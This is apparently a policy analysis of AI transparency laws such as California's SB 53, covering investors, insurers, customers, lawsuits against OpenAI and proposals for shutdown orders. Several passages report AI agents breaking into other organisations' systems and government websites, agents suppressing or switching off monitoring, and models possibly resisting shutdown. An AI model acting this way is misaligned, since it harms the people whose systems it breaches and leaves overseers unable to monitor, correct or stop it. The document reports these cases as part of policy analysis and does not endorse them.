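The strength of this deterrent depends on what happens after a report. In the earlier example, a company was deciding whether to delay a launch by a week. If whistleblowers raised its chance of paying California's maximum fine for one violation to 50%, the expected fine would be $500,000, far less than the cost of the delay. The company might be more afraid of publicity or a lawsuit under another law, particularly if an employee could supply documents showing that executives knew about the problem.

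Employees could also be staying silent out of fear. Sayidali and colleagues argue that a firing like the one in January discourages everyone still at the company, whatever the real reason for it. From 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports it has reviewed, alongside the state's summary of incidents reported by companies. If companies reported many incidents and employees reported few problems, that would be some evidence that companies were being more open. Low numbers in both would be harder to interpret, because employees might be afraid to report, companies might be following the rules, or the incidents might fall outside SB 53's narrow definitions.

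## Investors, insurers and customers as readers of the disclosures

People who think the transparency laws indirectly slow AI development expect investors, insurers and customers to punish careless developers. Disclosure has had this kind of effect in a few other industries, and in American mining it seems to have made work safer and slightly slower. Frontier developers have faced little of this pressure so far, and their investors and largest customers have mostly rewarded growth.

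### How publishing information is supposed to change conduct

Disclosure laws rely on a chain of reactions that Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call the "action cycle". The law requires a company to publish information. Readers notice it, work out what it means for them, and change what they buy or where they invest. The company then notices the change, recognises the cause and alters its behaviour. If any step fails, the company publishes the information but does not change its behaviour in response.

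Readers tend to use new information only when it helps with a choice they already face, reaches them while they are choosing and is easy to understand. Hospital report cards in New York and Pennsylvania met all three conditions poorly. Few patients knew about the cards, and most still chose hospitals on the advice of doctors, friends and relatives.

People may also use information for purposes legislators didn't intend. Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and paid less attention to saturated fat.

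A company concerned about its reputation may respond to a disclosure rule before anyone reacts to what it discloses, because it expects a reaction. According to Fung and colleagues, American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. An AI developer might similarly run an extra test because its transparency report would look thin without one. Disclosure may therefore have had an effect even if no customers left and the share price didn't fall.

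### The record in other industries

In 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress made American manufacturers report how many pounds of listed chemicals each factory released. The first figures from this Toxics Release Inventory came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. According to Fung and colleagues' summary, 40 companies whose share prices reacted sharply cut releases by 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, while comparable companies cut theirs by 0.17 pounds.

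Reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999, but it is disputed how much of this was due to disclosure. Some manufacturers changed their accounting methods or switched to chemicals that weren't on the list. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a 2005 working paper on oil refineries, Linda Bui attributes much of the improvement to ordinary limits on other air pollutants, which also reduced toxic releases. When she corrected earlier share price studies for all the companies reporting at the same time, the fall in oil companies' shares was no longer statistically significant. She thinks disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments that used the figures.

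Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the most famous success of disclosure, though part of that success is now in doubt. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade, which most restaurants had to display in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

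The last figure matters because higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and concluded that the fall in admissions could not be attributed to grading. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness was bound to decline afterwards, and it declined just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a comparison with the rest of California, but found no significant difference in a comparison with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have influenced restaurants in nearby counties too. The evidence that customers responded to the grades is therefore stronger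 than the evidence that they became ill less often.

The mining study is the most useful for the question of pace because it measured output as well as safety. Since 2010, American mine owners that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the same violations were already available on a public government website. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial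 reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), found changes in the same directions.

If disclosure had a similar effect on AI research as on mining, a developer would lose 0.9% of a year's work, or about three days. Mining is too different from AI research for this to be a forecast, but the mining result shows that investors' attention can make a company slightly slower as well as safer.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such successes are rare. Their book calls mandated disclosure perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law" (Ben-Shahar, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, 2014). They argue that most disclosures explain complicated facts in complicated language to people who have neither the training nor the wish to read them. Even a good form has to compete with all the others. A home buyer signing a mortgage receives at least 50 forms,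 so improving one hardly matters. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they add that expert intermediaries can advise the public without any disclosure law. *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in the same publication, objects that they ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work.

The criticism that disclosures overload their readers applies best to ordinary consumers. Large investors, insurers and corporate buyers employ people to read long documents, so overload is a smaller problem for them, though they may not care about the contents.

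### Why AI disclosures are harder to use

A diner comparing hygiene grades of A and B doesn't need to know anything about bacteria, and can walk to the next restaurant. When and where people see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on restaurants' pages cut intended purchases from low scorers by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%. Simple grades can still mislead if the inspections behind them are poor. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found flaws in how grading worked.

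SB 53 does not give readers a simple grade. Because developers set their own danger thresholds, a model that stays below one company's threshold may be more dangerous than a model that crosses another's. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to look for methods other than disclosure when there are no agreed measures or when nobody can explain the risk clearly, and both conditions arguably apply to catastrophic risk from AI.

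Mortgage lending suggests that the effect of disclosure also depends on whether a company needs an approval that the disclosures could jeopardize. American banks have to disclose whom they lend to, and regulators consider those figures when a bank asks to merge with another. Community groups could therefore threaten a merger the bank wanted. Home loans to Black borrowers rose by 94% between 1993 and 2000, although low interest rates and a strong economy helped. SB 53 doesn't tie its disclosures to a comparable approval.

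### Investors

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so no market price shows how investors reacted. Google and Meta have listed shares, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect of a safety report on their share prices would be hard to detect.

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026. US securities law requires such a filing to describe the risks to investors. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). It fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages. The risk section for SpaceX, which also develops AI models, fills 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

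In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models might resist shutdown, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

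The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing may not help an investor much. At 250 words a minute, it takes more than four and a half hours to read, and it has no score that an investor could compare with OpenAI's. It focuses on harm to shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The two kinds of harm overlap when an accident leads to lawsuits or new regulation, but shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many people an accident hurts.

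CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion despite these warnings. The investors may doubt the worst risks, or think that refusing to invest would not reduce them.

Anthropic has a financial incentive to grow. It has committed more than $800 billion to computing, in agreements that run as far as 2045, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. Spread evenly, that would be more than $40 billion a year, close to the annual rate of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Much of this cost is fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. The company warns that growing more slowly than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports. A long delay to an important model would therefore worry investors, even if it made the model safer.

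Investors seem to tolerate short pauses in training. Anthropic stopped some of its training for several weeks in the summer and still filed for its IPO in October. It is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit.

A stock market listing would give investors a faster way to react to bad news. In the mining study, a company's shares fell 0.41% on average when it reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. The same fall at a $1 trillion company would cost shareholders $4.1 billion, more than 4,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. An AI incident might move the price by more or less. Mine inspectors can order a closure that immediately costs the owner money, a power that the officials who receive AI incident reports don't have.

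Shareholders can't see California's confidential incident reports, but Congress could require AI developers to put safety incidents in their financial reports, as it did with mine operators. For now, investors press developers to avoid public accidents and otherwise grow as fast as possible.

### Insurers

Insurers should be the most careful readers, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer that charged more for a weak safety framework would give the developer a financial reason to improve it, and one that refused cover until the developer ran more tests could delay a release.

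Insurers have partly withdrawn from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses them doesn't need to read a developer's safety framework, because it won't pay claims for the excluded losses.

Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but far too little to cover a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 uses as its threshold for a catastrophe. Anthropic had agreed a month earlier to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported coverage.

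Specialist insurers have been more willing to cover the businesses that use AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard before offering cover. The audits check for failures like leaked data and wrong answers, which happen often enough for an insurer to estimate their cost. Insurance based on these audits encourages safer products but gives a developer no reason to train its next model more slowly. It could speed up adoption by making cautious companies willing to buy AI agents.

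Without insurance, developers have to bear large losses themselves, which gives them a reason to be cautious. It is only a weak reason when losses would exceed the company's worth, because bankruptcy would limit what it paid. There is no public evidence that an insurer has delayed a frontier model.

### Business customers

Anthropic's largest customers have much more bargaining power than an ordinary consumer. NDTV reports that five of them supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. A customer that large can ask for test results in private and write safety conditions into its contract, so it doesn't need SB 53 to get the information. This supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point that expert readers can manage without a disclosure law. Such contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often they mention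 safety frameworks or transparency reports.

In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy language models, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. A system card can therefore help a developer win a federal contract as well as comply with California's transparency law. But the memorandum was meant to keep politically biased models out of government, and it sets no limit on catastrophic risk.

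Most companies buy a model to do a job, so they want to know whether it is accurate, affordable and safe to use with their data. They have less reason to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, because that harm would fall mainly on other people. A system card may describe both a model's abilities and its dangers, but a buyer who reads only about the abilities will choose the most capable model. Developers then learn that more capable models sell better.

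The incidents of 2026 should have worried customers more than a distant catastrophe would, because agents that break into other people's systems might also misbehave inside a client's network. But Anthropic's customers do not seem to have left in large numbers after it disclosed its three incidents on 30 July. According to NDTV, its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and more than $33 billion in the first nine months, so it took in more from July to September than in the previous six months. Revenue might have grown faster without the incidents, and some customers may have been tied to contracts.

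Restaurant grades work partly because diners can choose a restaurant with an A, but AI customers who wanted to leave a provider also had few obviously safer alternatives. Customers considering a move from OpenAI to Anthropic after the attack on Hugging Face learned, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access too.

Customers push developers to make agents more controllable, since nobody wants to buy one that ignores instructions. This pressure could delay a particular release. But judging by Anthropic's sales, customers' money has mainly financed faster development.

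### The public

Most people will never read a safety framework, but intermediaries can summarize them in a simpler form. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an index that gives developers letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower.

This is closer to a restaurant grade than anything in SB 53, but users don't see it when they open a chatbot. The graders also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer can raise its grade by documenting its work better. The Toxics Release Inventory had a similar weakness. Journalists ranked factories by pounds of chemicals released, which gave managers a reason to reduce the total weight even where a smaller quantity of a more poisonous chemical did more harm.

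Anthropic's IPO filing suggests another limit on reputation as an incentive. According to Boston 25 News, the company warns in the filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. If so, careful developers would share the damage from a careless rival's accident. That gives them a reason to want rules for everyone, but it weakens the reward for being careful.

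Of these groups, the public is the most willing to accept slower development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. People who hold this view still use chatbots, and their survey answers don't reduce developers' revenue. The toxic chemical figures had little lasting effect on home buyers, employees or shoppers. Legislators and regulators used them much more, and could restrict the companies that had published them.

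## Lawsuits and investigations that draw on the disclosures

A judge can order a company to stop an activity, but SB 53 gives no official that power. In September 2026 Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI's development of new models. No court is known to have delayed a frontier training run. The main cases so far rely mostly on journalism, internal papers and documents that OpenAI published voluntarily.

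### How a published document becomes evidence

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. But the law doesn't affect remedies under other laws, so anyone with a claim under them can use what a developer has published.

The simplest claim is deception. Suppose a company's transparency report says outside evaluators tested a model for its ability to help make weapons, when they never saw it. The attorney general could seek a fine under SB 53 and also sue under California's unfair competition law, which lets a court order a company to stop a misleading practice. That law also covers business practices that break other laws, so if a company violates SB 53 by breaking its safety framework, the state might argue that a court can issue an order that SB 53 itself doesn't provide for. The company could answer that legislators chose a fine as the only penalty. No court appears to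 have decided the question.

In a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The company's framework can help show what care was reasonable. If the company promised two months of testing and did one week, a jury might use the promise as a benchmark. But courts don't usually treat a company's internal rules as settling what the law requires, partly because that would penalise companies for setting high standards. The injured person must also show that breaking the promise led to the harm, which is difficult when the framework deals with catastrophes and the claim concerns one person's conversations with a chatbot.

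Only investors who bought shares at a price inflated by a false statement about something important can sue to recover what they lost when the truth came out. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its safety documents could contain such statements. A successful claim wouldn't stop a training run, and a long list of risk warnings helps a company defend itself.

Lawsuits can also expose what a company didn't publish. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant internal documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. Lawyers suing a developer can use its published framework to work out what to ask for. In a suit against OpenAI, for example, they could request the Safety Advisory Group's advice on a particular model and any record of executives overruling that advice. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but a court might still be able to order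 a developer to hand over its own copy. If a judge dismisses the claim early, the lawyers may never see these documents.

### Florida's request to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It accuses the defendants of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing it could encourage violence, self-harm and unhealthy dependence.

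The complaint uses OpenAI's framework much as the negligence example does. It alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week in 2024 to launch a day before Google released a competing model, although the Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by third-party auditors. As evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger, the complaint quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. It also contrasts OpenAI's pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on controlling advanced AI with claims that the team responsible received 1% to 2%. OpenAI made the framework, the report and the pledge public voluntarily, before SB 53 existed.

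In June, Florida asked for damages, fines and permanent orders covering OpenAI's marketing, warnings and use of children's data. It did not ask for a limit on training. The fines can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If the court found one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion.

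Florida went further on 28 September by asking for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. None of the transparency laws requires approval before a company develops a model.

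*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida based the request on the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including attempts to hack US government websites. The state also relied on the company's public statements. OpenAI's leaders had been calling for governments to help slow AI development, so Florida argues in the motion that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

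The request faces several legal obstacles. Florida's trade practices law covers activities such as advertising, offering and distributing a product, but it isn't clear that training an unreleased model counts. The negligence and nuisance claims might reach further, but the judge would have to accept that a model can endanger Floridians before its release. The agents' attacks make that easier to argue. OpenAI could also object that the June complaint never asked for limits on development. Even a sympathetic judge would need to decide who should approve new models and by what standard.

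OpenAI responded to Florida's request to halt its model development by saying that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The judge had not ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* covered the request, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October while the motion, which Florida had filed three days earlier, was still pending.

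### Other states

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack on 3 August. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including its policies for safe testing and any staff concerns about safeguards, and warned that courts could punish it if it did not. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely.

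The letter relies on news reports and on posts by OpenAI and Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois are not among the 15 states, and the letter doesn't cite any document that their transparency laws require. OpenAI could refuse the request, although the attorneys general said they intended to take "all steps necessary". Stopping the tests wouldn't directly stop training, but it might delay a release, because OpenAI's framework ties its safeguards to a model's hacking ability, which would be hard to measure without such tests. If OpenAI released the model anyway, it would know less about the danger.

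California's lawsuit of 16 November, which relies on older laws rather than SB 53, covers more of the development process than Florida's original complaint did. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" and wants a judge to order changes in its business practices. Such an order could in principle include conditions on training.

The Associated Press reports that Bonta used OpenAI's research against it. In October the company had disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish either finding. The law might have required it to tell the state about the agents confidentially, either in a summary of internal-use risk or in an incident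 report. It would have required an incident report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. California's case therefore shows that disclosure can help a prosecutor, but it provides little evidence about mandatory disclosure.

At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. Those cases concern harms such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of paranoia, and they are most likely to affect how the chatbot behaves and who may use it.

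### Private lawsuits

Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides or violence that they connect to ChatGPT. In one group of cases, survivors and relatives of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University say the chatbot helped the gunman. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss several amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

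These cases don't depend on SB 53's documents, which deal with catastrophic risk. A family's main remedy is compensation. Large awards could make OpenAI redesign ChatGPT, for example by ending conversations about violence sooner, but the company could do that while continuing to train larger models.

Discovery in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business uncovered evidence about safety, even though the remedies concerned money and control of the company. Florida's complaint cites the deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about memos he had sent to the board. According to the complaint, the memos accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors about internal safety protocols. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board lacked confidence in the information it received. Altman described himself at the trial as an honest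 and trustworthy businessman.

None of this was technical evidence that could show whether a particular model was safe. The best-known document was the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which dealt largely with money and the company's structure. In May 2026, the jury heard entries he had written in 2017. Once the evidence was public, though, it soon appeared in other cases, and Florida quoted the diary in its complaint less than a month later.

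### Federal inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Senate have opened inquiries too. The FTC can demand internal documents before it sues anyone, and it can act against companies that deceive their customers. A published safety framework would give the FTC a clear promise to compare with a company's conduct, but the FTC doesn't need a state disclosure law to investigate.

An FTC settlement can affect training. In 2021 the agency required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That remedy dealt with data the company had obtained or kept deceptively. Extending it to a dangerous but lawfully trained model would be a much larger step. A Senate committee can subpoena documents, question executives in public and propose legislation, but it can't order a developer to stop training.

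### Challenges to disclosure laws

Developers can also go to court to avoid disclosing information. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued over AB 2013, a separate California law that makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. According to Mondaq, xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

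The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets, but the forced-speech argument might be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's social media company, against part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Courts are more willing to accept rules that require plain facts about a product, such as a model's release date, but a company's explanation of what makes a risk catastrophic is closer to an opinion. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company write its own explanation and requires only that the explanation be honest.

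If a court struck down SB 53's duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow that framework would probably end too. Developers would have somewhat less paperwork, and California would lose its most direct way to enforce their promises. Florida's case and the injury suits could continue, because they don't depend on SB 53.

### Reasons to publish less

Litigation gives lawyers a reason to keep public documents short. On AB 2013, Mondaq advises companies to prepare public versions of their data records that protect trade secrets, and to plan a response to litigation before disclosing anything. It also warns that reporting the use of copyrighted material may alert the owners to a possible lawsuit.

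Safety disclosures carry a similar risk. A rival's lawyer who reads California's complaint will notice that OpenAI's research on disabled monitoring became evidence against the company, and might advise publishing only a general statement that monitoring has limitations. Florida's motion could likewise make executives more guarded when they speak publicly about slowing down.

Under SB 53, a developer that discloses little must still cover the required subjects and avoid misleading statements. Saying little is also risky, since Bonta's accusations against OpenAI include a lack of transparency. A vague public document doesn't shield internal emails from discovery, and those emails may show that executives knew more. Companies may respond by having staff write less down or by involving lawyers in sensitive safety reviews, since communications seeking legal advice are usually protected from discovery.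 Either practice could leave their engineers with a poorer record of what went wrong.

### Whether lawsuits can affect the pace

Lawsuits probably have little effect on the current pace of frontier development, mainly because they arrive late. Florida sued over GPT-4o's testing about two years after OpenAI released the model, and by then the company had reached GPT-5.5. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court in September. California sued within four months of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, but by then OpenAI had paused training, changed its safeguards and resumed.

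A temporary injunction is the main exception, because a judge can grant one before the trial. If Florida won its motion and OpenAI had to wait two months for outside approval of each new model, the delay would be far longer than any that SB 53's paperwork could cause. But the injunction would apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic and Google could keep training, so the frontier would slow by the full two months only if OpenAI were at least two months ahead of them.

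The threat of very large damages could matter even without an order. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety. Taking that amount from a $20 billion annual budget for research and training computing would force the company in the earlier examples to cancel most of that year's work, but it would more likely raise money from investors or spread the payments over several years. Because the Meta claims concerned harm to children, a developer that feared a settlement of similar size would have more reason to change its consumer products than to delay a frontier training run.

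## Transparency laws as groundwork for stricter rules or a substitute for them

A disclosure law could slow frontier development years after it takes effect if it helps legislators write rules that can stop a model, or protect the present pace if they decide that disclosure is enough. California has moved towards stricter rules since it passed SB 53, but this seems to be much more because of the incidents of 2026 than because of anything developers filed under the law.

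### The case for starting with disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's working group, set out the "trust but verify" approach, and Ziosi and colleagues developed it in November 2026. Disclosure lets the government avoid choosing between legislating too early and too late, because it places little burden on developers and gives the government several things that a stricter law would need.

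The most obvious way transparency laws lay the groundwork for stricter rules is by giving legislators evidence. Suppose legislators want to stop AI agents from escaping test environments. If incident reports show that most escapes began with a badly configured network, they can require companies to check their networks. Without the reports, they might require a shutdown button, which does little good if nobody notices the escape for weeks.

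A stricter law also has to define whom it covers and what counts as an incident. Mistakes in these definitions do less damage in a disclosure law, where they lead to a missing report, than in a licensing law, where they could block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. California found such a mistake when officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting categories.

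A stricter law would also need officials to enforce it, and those who have spent a few years reading safety frameworks should be better at judging whether a model is too dangerous to run. Some of this expertise is already moving into government. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, though Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI.

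Finally, governments need outside evaluators they can trust. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate tests before they allow its release. Such a requirement would cause long queues if only a handful of organisations could run the tests.

Fist, Khan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the pace of development in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They propose defining thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky, and giving companies that cross one incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. They think this will be impossible without preparation, so they want the government to start by learning more about automated research and hiring people who understand it. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, which is partly why they prefer steps that would be useful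 either way.

### What SB 53 contributes, and when

SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, taking account of new technology, international standards and the views of interested groups (Governor of California, 2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, and the legislature has to make any change. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update one of the bill's definitions by regulation (California State Assembly, 2025), which would have been much quicker than passing a new statute.

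The yearly summaries of incidents and of employees' reports also begin in 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the deadline for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give researchers outside the companies the means to study large models.

California's main proposals for stricter rules appeared six weeks before any of these deadlines. The Office of Emergency Services helped prepare the proposals and could have drawn on the confidential reports it had received since January. But the office had taken a narrow view of which incidents companies must report, so it may have received few.

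SB 53 has also left a gap in the evidence that matters most for the pace of development. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much AI companies have automated their research, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas improve new models. The confidential summaries of internal-use risk that companies send to California don't have to measure how much the research has sped up. At the end of 2026, a legislator who wanted to limit automated research would still have had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

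### From audits to shutdown orders

The table lists the main steps since SB 53 and shows whether each adds information, a standard of conduct or a gate, and what seems to have prompted it.

| Step | Date | What it adds | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Information, through yearly audits | The California and New York laws; legislators passed it before the Hugging Face attack |
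| OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 | 21 August 2026 | A standard for monitoring and security during training | The attack |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Standards for auditors and verifiers | Legislators introduced both in 2025, before the attack |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | A voluntary standard for companies | It followed the summer's incidents |
| California's recommendations | 18 November 2026 | More information, state standards, shutdown orders and a possible gate on some research | The incidents |

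SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and integrity. Neither seems to require frontier developers to hire a verifier or auditor, since Newsom asked soon afterwards for advice on whether to make that compulsory.

The Governor of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. The order gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. It also asks the agency for advice on placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories, having verifiers check safety frameworks and transparency reports, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident.

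The reasons Newsom gives in the order include attempts to make bioweapons with AI, agents that hacked other companies, and industry leaders' calls to pace development. He cites SB 53 as an earlier achievement but mentions nothing the state learned from any framework, transparency report or incident report filed under it. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, likewise attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI and notes that it revived parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

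The White House took a milder approach. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Ignoring the accord breaks no law, but a company could face legal trouble for falsely telling customers that it complies.

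### What the November recommendations would allow

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes powers that could stop a model and limit some of the research behind the next one. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the report as outside experts.

The clearest of these powers is the emergency shutdown order. Officials could issue one if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*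 (2026) describes the power as intended for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

If regulators could order shutdowns, a developer could still train and release a model without prior approval. Officials would have to notice the danger and act, as the European Commission must before it can have a model withdrawn. Most models would probably never be affected.

The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, could matter much more for the pace of development. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the limit as a "power to cap" the development and use of such systems. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it a ban.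 A ban would apply from the start, while officials might never use a power to cap.

Suppose automated researchers let a company build its next model in six months instead of twelve. A cap that kept them out of this work would bring the time back to twelve months, a far longer delay than any paperwork could cause. The company might try to avoid the cap by moving the research to another state, so the delay would also depend on how widely California could apply the cap.

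Another recommendation would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing would be a gate at every stage if a developer had to fix any fault before continuing, but it would only add information if the developer just had to publish the result. The governor's announcement leaves open which of these would apply.

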